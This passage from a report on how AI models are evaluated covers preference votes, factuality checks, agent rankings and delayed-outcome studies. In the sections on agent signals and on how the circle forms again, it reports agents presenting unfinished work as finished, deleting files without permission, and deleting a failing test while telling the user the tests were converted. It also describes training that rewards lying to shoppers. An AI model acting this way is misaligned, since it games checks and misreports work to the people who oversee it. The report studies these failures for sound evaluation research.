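- An untimed expert panel can settle questions that no program can, as the readers behind Wen and colleagues' questions did. A good argument can mislead experts too, so the panel should agree on the answer before reading any model's.

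An automatic test can still depend on human votes. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of Arena visitors' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena uses the scores while human votes accumulate. Because the reward models are fitted to votes, they may have learned the voters' mistakes.

Not every benchmark is an independent check on win rates. The catalogue that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, published with *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes both kinds. EnterpriseOps-Gym checks the state of a set of databases after an AI agent has worked on them. GDPval-AA covers tasks from 44 occupations, but its ratings come from blind pairwise comparisons, as win rates do.

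### Drawing tasks from real use

Known-answer tasks support a claim about everyday use only if they resemble the tasks people ordinarily give AI models. In one week in 2026, people gave Arena's AI agents 160,480 tasks. Arena reports that 26.4% were writing and debugging code, 10.8% were research and lookup, and 10.6% were planning and brainstorming. Most planning and brainstorming requests have no established answer.

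Suppose a test covers code and research, which make up 37.2% of these tasks, and a new model succeeds 10 points more often on them. This improvement adds 3.7 points to its success rate across all tasks. A fall of 6 points on everything else would cancel that gain, but the test wouldn't detect the fall. An evaluator should therefore publish the share of real use that the test covers.

The surest way to get realistic tasks is to draw them from real prompts. Arena did this for a safety ranking of AI agents, according to the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). From 180,000 real conversations, it took 735 requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud. Arena ran each request five times on each of fifteen models in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models graded the results. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs. In 29.5%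 of cases, the agent took some action before refusing, which a grader who read only the final message would have missed.

The least cautious model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of the repeated runs. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have complied at least once in five tries with 1 − 0.558⁵, or 95%, of them. It did so with only 68.3%, so its failures were concentrated on particular requests. An evaluator with a limited number of runs therefore learns more from new requests than from repeats, just as new answers are more informative than repeats when measuring raters' errors.

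### Keeping the answers out of training

An evaluator can keep the questions private or keep replacing them. LiveCodeBench, for example, continually collects new problems from programming contests. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives even private questions the first time the model is tested. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but it could pay people to write one.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal a leak. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models this way in October 2026, and their scores averaged 0.2 points lower on its public questions than on its private ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. That is good evidence against widespread memorisation, though one or two models could have a larger gap that the average doesn't show.

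Keeping test items secret doesn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena, when announcing new funding in October, argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once this happens. Arena sells an alternative to fixed benchmarks, so it benefits from the argument. Still, known-answer items are harder to recognise when mixed with ordinary prompts, and mixing them in takes little effort.

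### Arena's factuality leaderboard

On 14 July 2026, Arena added an optional version of its text and search rankings that takes account of factual errors. Style control adjusts for features that might distract voters from an error, whereas here Arena looks for the errors themselves. Arena describes the method as follows:

1. Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web.
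2. AI search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it's true. Arena then adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.
4. Arena fits one set of ratings to these results and the human votes together. The factuality results have a default weight of 25%.

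If m_A and m_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the result for A is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m_A − m_B)/τ))

The constant τ sets how large a gap between averages must be to count as a decisive win, and Arena chose it so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If τ were 0.1, an average of 0.95 for A against 0.85 for its opponent would count as 0.73 of a win for A.

When only one answer makes checkable claims, the factuality comparison is a tie if those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer if they are false. When neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts. An answer therefore never loses the factuality comparison by making no checkable claims.

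Because Arena uses averages, an answer with two false claims out of 20 scores about the same as an answer with one out of 10, even though the first has twice as many errors. This is a weakness if people are impressed by the amount of detail, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest.

By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In 76% of the text battles, at least one answer contained a checkable claim. Text answers averaged five claims, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors occurred at random across claims, about half of five-claim answers would contain an error (1 − 0.87⁵ = 0.50). The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Some errors are also minor, since Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the checking as "very pedantic".

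### How the rankings moved

As Arena increased the weight on factuality, most of the models that voters liked best lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. These results date from July, and several of these companies have released newer models since.

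The trend over time is more relevant to circularity. Nearly every developer's models had become more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's had stayed at about the same level for a year. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series.

If the circularity argument is correct, approval should rise while accuracy stays flat. But this could also happen if newer models gave more useful answers with the same share of errors, or if people began asking harder questions. Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores, so a model's popularity is a poor indicator of how factual it is.

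### What a 25% weight does

With only two models, the effect of the weight is easy to calculate. Let v be the share of votes that model A wins, f its average factuality result, and w the weight on factuality. Ignoring a small technical penalty that Arena adds, the fitted probability that A wins is

p = (1 − w)v + wf

Suppose voters prefer A 60% of the time, but its average factuality result against B is 0.35.

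| Weight on factuality | Fitted chance that A wins | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70 |
| 25% | 53.8% | 26 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 100% | 35% | −108 |

At the default weight, A loses most of its lead but stays ahead. Arena's claim that models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" depends on how close the votes are. With a weight of 25%, A stays ahead whenever f is greater than 2 − 3v. If A wins 51% of the votes, it loses its lead once f falls below 0.47, which is only a slight disadvantage in factuality. If it wins more than two-thirds of the votes, it stays ahead even if it loses every factuality comparison. Arena's claim is plausible because the leading models are so close together in votes.

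Arena gave factuality a 25% weight to balance it against preference. It argues against 100% because a model could then do well by saying almost nothing, and most people would rather have a detailed answer that is 90% true than a very short one that is entirely true. That's reasonable for a general ranking, but someone who wants to know about accuracy needs the factuality result by itself, along with the average number of claims per answer, because votes still make up three-quarters of the blended rating.

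### How well the checker works

Arena validated its checker by calibrating it. A checker is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives an 80% probability are true. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a checker can find errors. If 87% of claims are true, a checker that gives every claim a probability of 87% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish false claims from true ones.

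The rates at which the checker accepts true claims (T) and false claims (F) matter more. Arena's announcement gives neither rate, nor does it compare the checker's errors across different companies' models. Suppose two models are equally accurate, with 87% of their claims true, and the checker accepts 95% of true claims from both. If it accepts 20% of the first model's false claims and 50% of the second's, the first will appear to be 85% accurate and the second 89%. This is a realistic worry, because Fiedler found such differences when a judge model graded exam answers.

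The checker also covers only part of what makes an answer correct. Arena rightly skips opinions and fiction, but it also can't check claims about the conversation itself. Arena's example is an answer stating that the model ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. An answer can also contain only true claims and still omit an important warning or recommend the wrong thing.

### Agent Arena and its signals

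AI agents leave a record of what they did, so an evaluator can look at more than their final answers. Arena's Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026, used five signals from sessions in which people worked with a single agent, instead of votes between two answers. Two of the signals, recovery from failed commands and calls to tools that don't exist, came from the agent's actions.

By November the ranking used four signals, each with equal weight. Calls to nonexistent tools were no longer among them.

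| Signal | What it measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | Whether the user's last click on a task approves or disapproves it | The user |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | The user |
| Steerability | Whether responses satisfy the user without repeated corrections | The user's reactions |
| Bash Reliability | How often the agent's commands fail through its own mistakes | A judge model |

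So three of the four still depend on user approval. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares its results with the average model's, so no model benefits from having users who chose easier tasks. But random assignment can't show whether users were right to approve the work.

An agent can also win more approval by presenting unfinished work as finished. Arena has seen agents do this, though not often, and calls it "bluffing".

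Signals that don't depend on users need checking too. Arena originally used simple rules to detect failed commands. The rules wrongly counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden inside longer commands, so in October Arena replaced them with a judge model. Arena also changed the scoring, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Steerability had a similar flaw until September, because an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score by fixing them.

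The choice of signal affects which model ranks first. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November and based on more than a million sessions, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points. On Task Completion alone, it was second, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead therefore came from the other signals, two of which also depend on how users react.

Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October, is more useful for catching false reports. Arena counts three kinds of failure: acting without permission, attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and claiming to have completed an unfinished task. The third kind includes many of the claims that the factuality checker can't assess. If an agent says it ran a test, the session record should show whether it did.

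The first version of the index compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena found that leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't.

### A test that penalises guessing

Judging models by approval rewards guessing. Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 30% of replies that admit not knowing the answer. Even a guess with no chance of being right then earns more approval than admitting ignorance. The 30% is invented, but Hosking and colleagues found that refusals lowered raters' scores much more than factual errors did.

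AA-Omniscience removes this incentive. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it as a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, and declining to answer costs nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing changes its expected score by

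p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above one half, so a model should guess only when it's more likely to be right than wrong.

In results published in autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct. The remaining figures for the first and third models follow approximately from the published ones:

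| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or no answer | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave about four times as many wrong answers. A rater without an answer key could easily prefer it, since it gave a definite answer to about 90% of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon to about 64%. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For someone who checks every answer anyway, Claude Fable 5.1's higher accuracy may matter more.

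The test measures what a model can recall, which is a small part of what people use it for. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent generated the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, so they don't come from real users, and the agent could have introduced errors.

Tests like this also become less useful as models improve. The October version removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Other tests have almost no room left to measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

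People can keep voting for the better of two answers after models have solved every question on a fixed test, as a write-up of a conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) points out. But if both answers are correct, the choice must depend on something else, such as clarity or tone, so a continuing rise in votes on such questions isn't evidence that models have become more accurate.

### How the circle can form again

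Once a developer uses a test to train or select models, the test becomes a target, just as votes do. An agent can sometimes pass program tests without doing the work, although these tests seem safer than human judges because charm doesn't affect the result.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent couldn't convert one failing test, so it deleted it. It noted the deletion in its private reasoning, then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick beside the words. Anyone who checked only for failing tests would have found one fewer than before.

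Agents severely overstated their success in about 2% of the sessions. In some sessions, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway. The study doesn't show what caused this behaviour, but training that rewards an agent for having no failing tests would also reward it for deleting tests that fail.

Evaluators can prevent this trick by running the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit. They should also keep some tests hidden. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of comparable hidden ones, the agent has probably fitted it to the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

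Tests can also be wrong. Artificial Analysis lists several that their makers have had to revise. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected instructions and software environments so that agents wouldn't lose marks for faults in the test. Harvey LAB v1.1, a test of legal work, now gives no credit to a document that meets every grading criterion but contains a serious fabrication. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers, which training on the test would encourage.

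A model used to check answers may share the tested model's mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with established answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, strong models favoured them more often than weaker models favoured theirs.

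Some apparent self-preference may reflect ignorance rather than favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often a judge wrongly voted for its own answer with how often it wrongly voted for another model's incorrect answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison. In the others, the judge may have been unable to recognise a wrong answer to a question it had got wrong itself.

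So using a judge from another company isn't enough if the judge and the model it grades get the same questions wrong. Giving the judge a correct reference answer reduces this problem, because the judge then only has to compare the model's answer with the reference.

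## Checking what happened after people acted on the answers

Reference answers can't help when nobody can write one, as with which television a particular person should buy or whether they should leave their job. But people do act on such advice, and an evaluator can later measure what happened. This is called a delayed outcome, and it is measured after the person has acted, not by their impression at the time.

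### The forecast inside an immediate rating

Most effects of advice come later, so an immediate rating is partly a forecast, often based mainly on the advice itself. If a shop's chatbot says a television has the resolution a customer needs, the customer expects a good purchase and rates the chatbot highly, whether or not the claim is true. A customer who rates the chatbot after the television arrives can base the rating on the television itself.

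Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference with two quantities. Let s be the true state of the world, such as the features a product really has, and let U(s) be how well things turn out for the user, given s and what they do after the conversation. Then

foresight value = average of U(s) over the states that the user believes are likely

hindsight value = average of U(s) over the states that a separate model of the world predicts

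The user takes the same action in both cases. The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value because the conversation isn't an input to the world model.

Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution. U is 1 if they buy one with 8K, −1 if they buy one without it, and 0 if they buy nothing. None of the televisions on sale has 8K.

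| What the assistant does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that one set has 8K, leaving the buyer 95% sure, and they buy it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | −1 |
| Says that none of them has 8K, and the buyer leaves | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight rewards the lie, and training on hindsight rewards the honest answer.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a short wait can miss. In their full definition, U adds up rewards over time and multiplies each one by a further factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay. If a rater sees only the first N steps, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

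γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 10. After 10 steps, up to 3.1 of that could still be unseen, and after 50 steps, less than 0.05. How long to wait depends on how slowly the consequences arrive. Thirty days may be plenty to judge advice about a television but is far too short for advice about a pension.

### A simulated shop

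Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop. Each customer saw three products of one kind, such as laptops or dishwashers, and needed one particular feature. The assistant could see a table of every product's price and features, while the customer had to ask. Real utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For buying a product with the feature, it was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

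The training feedback came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people. The model played a customer who talked to two shops' assistants, decided what to buy and said which shop's service was more satisfying. In ordinary training, it gave this verdict right after the conversations. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was first told whether the purchase had the feature the customer needed.

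Under ordinary training, the satisfaction of Llama 2 7B's customers rose to 0.97 while their real utility fell to −0.71, both on scales from −1 to 1. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. When the simulated customers saw outcomes before rating the assistant, satisfaction rose to 0.41 and utility to 0.18. A developer who compared only the two satisfaction scores would still have chosen the assistant from ordinary training.

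The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When Llama 2 7B, the model in training, also predicted the outcomes, utility still reached 0.12. A simulation that excludes the conversation will contain errors, but the assistant can't skew them in its own favour through what it tells the customer.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Half used a version of Llama 3 8B trained in the ordinary way, and half used a version trained with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Afterward, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

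| | Ordinary training | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differed by much less than their margin of error, so a satisfaction survey at that point would have shown no clear difference between the assistants. These ratings correlated significantly with real utility only for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, which was the mostly truthful one.

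These participants spent none of their own money, learned the outcome within minutes, and had one clear requirement to check, so their decisions were simpler than real ones. The evidence that the language model behaves like a human customer is also thin. The model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues tested, but that result is compatible with a true match rate as low as 74%.

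### Misjudging a result after living through it

In the shop, people could judge the answer just by finding out whether the television had 8K. Many other outcomes can be judged only by comparing them with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody gets to see. Someone who finishes a job in two hours with an AI tool doesn't know how long it would have taken without one.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers paid 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on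 each task.

Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long tasks took, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and they had never seen the same task done both with and without AI. For outcomes like this, the evaluator needs a comparison group, because asking people again later isn't enough.

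The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found support for both "19% slower" and "24% more hours", depending on how one averages the tasks. With a method suited to such a small group, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from −0.2% to 41.6%. Even the lower end is far from the 20% saving the programmers reported. The tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, and the programmers knew their projects unusually well. The trial is therefore better evidence about people's impressions than about what AI can do for programmers now.

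In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It thinks the real speed-up is likely to be larger than these figures.

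METR still uses surveys because they are cheap, and in May it published one on AI's effects on speed and value. But METR (2026) says the most severe problem with surveys is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### Medical decisions and personal advice

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which chatbots raised people's approval without improving their decisions. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+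 or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and the overall rate was 43%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a chatbot. Yet participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes. The other two chatbots had no significant effect on this.

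Given the full case, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Some participants left out important symptoms. All three chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations or more, but other participants didn't pick up the right suggestion. Testing the models alone on questions with known answers would have missed these problems. For some cases, models scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions, while people using them scored below 20%.

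Testing with simulated users didn't reveal the problems either. When a language model played the patient, it did better than real participants, and its scores didn't reliably predict which cases people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about training with simulated customers, which Liang and colleagues did, although deciding whether to buy a television is a much simpler task.

Bean and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their participants weren't ill. The study also measured whether people chose the right kind of care, not whether they got better.

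Other studies followed people's mood and well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with chatbots that either sought a personal relationship with the user or avoided one. The relationship-seeking version made people feel 2.5 percentage points more positive right after a conversation. The benefit shrank with repeated use, and users' psychological and social health didn't improve. Someone who compared the versions by mood at the end of each chat would have chosen the relationship-seeking one, even though its benefit didn't last.

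The people harmed by an answer may not be the ones rating it. In a study of advice on personal dilemmas, summarised by Stanford (2026), overly agreeable chatbots left users less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but users still preferred these chatbots. This change in attitude doesn't show that anyone's relationships suffered.

Whether people follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships or, in a control group, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Nearly 60% of the control group also said they had followed advice,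 so these reports may not measure very precisely what people did.

### Learning that students didn't notice

Immediate impressions can also miss a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All the students then took a test without it, and another a week later.

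Students who had been allowed to use AI rated their own knowledge about the same as the control group did, but scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the control group averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, though a gap that size could be due to chance. Nobody broke the rules during the later test, but some students did during the first, more of them in the AI group, which may account for about a fifth of the original gain.

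The submitted essays were a less reliable guide to learning. Students who had AI write for them got better marks than the control group on their first essay, but had no advantage a week later when they wrote without help. Few students used AI this way, and they chose to do so, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports another trial, in which a platform randomly assigned 165 pupils in UK schools to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The trial found that pupils learned at least as much with the supervised AI. This is evidence that the tutoring worked, but it doesn't show whether pupils' ratings would have revealed that. AI doesn't always help people learn, however. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming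 library did substantially worse on a later test taken without AI.

### Activity without an outcome

Developers sometimes cite usage or output figures as a more objective alternative to ratings. These figures measure what people did, which may be only weakly related to what they achieved.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete tools were associated with a 40% rise in commits (saved sets of code changes). The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But MIT Sloan reports that projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

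Their explanation is that AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to do the rest of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one can hardly replace the other. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity and equal weight on each kind of effort, raising AI effort by 180% increases output by 24%, and raising it without limit increases output by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a huge rise in activity can produce a modest rise in results.

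This study includes no ratings, so it can't show whether developers approved of tools that didn't help them. It also wasn't randomised, and developers who adopt AI tools may have been about to become busier anyway. It is still a reason not to treat commits as an outcome. Becker and colleagues' trial gives another reason. When programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time, even though they finished more slowly.

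### Designing an outcome check

An evaluator who wants to know whether approval tracks outcomes has to collect both from the same people:

1. Assign people at random to the new model or the old one. If they choose for themselves, differences in outcome may come from differences between the people.
2. Before anyone takes part, write down the outcome, the date for measuring it and the method of analysis. Otherwise the evaluator can choose among several defensible results, as *Counting the Bandages* demonstrates.
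3. Ask for a rating straight after the answer.
4. On the chosen date, measure the outcome from a record if there is one, such as a test score or a payment, instead of asking for an impression.
5. Include everyone in the analysis, even people who ignored the answer. Those who follow advice may differ from those who don't, and a persuasive model may change who follows it.
6. Chase the people who don't respond.

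The evaluator can then calculate, for each model, what share of the people with bad outcomes had approved the answer at the time. This is a delayed counterpart of the false positive rate, F. It's less exact, because good advice sometimes turns out badly, but random assignment makes bad luck about equally common in both groups. If the share is higher for the new model, its users are less able to recognize answers that will lead to bad outcomes.

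Non-response matters because people with bad outcomes may be more or less willing to reply than others. If a share m of people don't reply, and a share p of the others report success, the true success rate could be anywhere from (1 − m)p to (1 − m)p + m. That range is 5 percentage points wide with 5% missing, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, and 40 points wide with 40% missing, which is far more than the likely difference between two models. Paying people to return helps. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back.

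### How long to wait and how many people to ask

Suppose a chatbot helps people claim compensation for delayed flights, and the outcome is whether the airline pays. With the old model, 60% of users eventually get paid. The developer hopes the new model will raise this to 65% among people who follow its advice. If 70% follow it, the rate across all users rises by only 3.5 points, to 63.5%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

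n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For 60% and 63.5%, that is about 3,020. If everyone followed the advice, the difference would be 5 points and 1,470 would be enough.

The developer also has to decide when to check. Suppose airlines settle half of successful claims within 20 days, 80% within 40 days and 95% within 60 days. An early check finds fewer payments in both groups and a smaller difference between them, so the study needs more people to detect it. The table assumes that 90% of users reply, that 300 people a day join the study and that following up with the others takes two weeks.

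| Check after | Payments made by then | People needed in both groups | Days to enrol them | Days until the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50% | 24,300 | 81 | 115 |
| 40 days | 80% | 11,100 | 37 | 91 |
| 60 days | 95% | 7,600 | 26 | 100 |

The shortest waiting period requires the most people and takes the longest to produce a result. Waiting 60 days instead of 40 delays the result by nine days, but requires 3,500 fewer people and misses fewer late payments. Detecting that a model wins 53.5% of votes rather than 50% takes about 1,600 votes and no waiting period, which helps explain why developers rely on votes.

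### Objections to relying on outcomes

Outcome checks are a poor way to approve every release because a developer may have replaced the model before the result arrives, but they can still show how far to trust faster measures. If ratings and outcomes favour the same model in one check, there is more reason to trust ratings for similar requests in future. That trust should end when the training changes, since Wen and colleagues found that training can change how many wrong answers people approve.

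Outcomes are also hard to attribute to the chatbot's advice, because an airline's decision depends on many other things. Random assignment balances these out on average, but it requires a larger sample. It fails when people refuse to accept their assignment, as in METR's follow-up. Refusal should be less of a problem when comparing two models than when comparing AI with no AI, because everyone gets a model and nobody needs to know which one.

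Harms that people never discover are harder to deal with. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, though another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer got what they asked for, so even a rating after delivery would have been favourable. The researchers' training method may encourage such recommendations, because the simulated customer never learned about the products it didn't buy. Only someone with the full price list could see that the customer had overpaid. An evaluator should therefore have an expert with access to all the facts review a sample of cases, including ones that seem to have gone well.

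A large study can also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 users suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 1,000 people in a million would be harmed.

Outcomes can also become training targets. A shop that trained its assistant to reduce returns might get one that talks customers out of returning things. Ratings given after the outcome have a similar problem if the assistant is still talking to the user, because it can influence how they interpret what happened. Liang and colleagues' method guards against this by keeping the conversation out of the simulation, but a real follow-up survey doesn't have that protection. Some signals that look like outcomes, such as the last click on a task in Arena's agent ranking, actually measure approval. The safest outcomes for evaluation are ones that the model can't affect by talking, like a payment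 or a supervised test, and that the developer has kept out of training.

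## A worked audit of one win-rate claim

Few real win rates come with every kind of evidence, so this section uses an invented company, with invented models and results, to show how the checks fit together. Suppose the company, Harrow, makes an assistant that answers questions about tax and benefits. It releases a new version, Harrow 2, and announces that users preferred Harrow 2's answers to Harrow 1's 60% of the time and that the new version is "more accurate".

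Real announcements use similar figures. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that users of its coding tool preferred the new model to its predecessor about 70% of the time. In November 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 was preferred to the version it replaced 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic.

### The claim and the training behind it

The auditor starts by writing down what "accurate" means, which here is the share of answers to tax and benefits questions that match an established answer. Under this definition, preference is only a proxy for accuracy. For automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends settling the definition precisely and in advance because it limits what anyone can claim from the results.

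The next thing to rule out is luck. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes needed to have a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

votes ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

For a 60% win rate, that is 263 votes. Harrow collected 2,000, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points, so the preference is real. But the 2,000 votes exclude ties. If a quarter of all comparisons were ties, Harrow 2 won 45% of the total and lost 30%.

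Harrow then tells the auditor that it trained the model using a reward model fitted to choices made by users of its app. The 2,000 votes came from the same app. Harrow compared four candidate versions and chose one before collecting these votes, so lucky selection didn't inflate the 60%. But the same kind of judgement shaped both the training and the test, which is the condition for circularity.

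### How many wrong answers to collect

The auditor now wants to know whether users approve more of Harrow 2's wrong answers than of Harrow 1's, and decides that a rise in the false positive rate (F) from 40% to 50% would be worth detecting. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out the formula already used in the flight-compensation example. With these figures it becomes

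n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With these values, the auditor needs about 385 wrong answers from each version. If 60% of answers are correct, getting that many wrong ones takes about 960 answers from each version.

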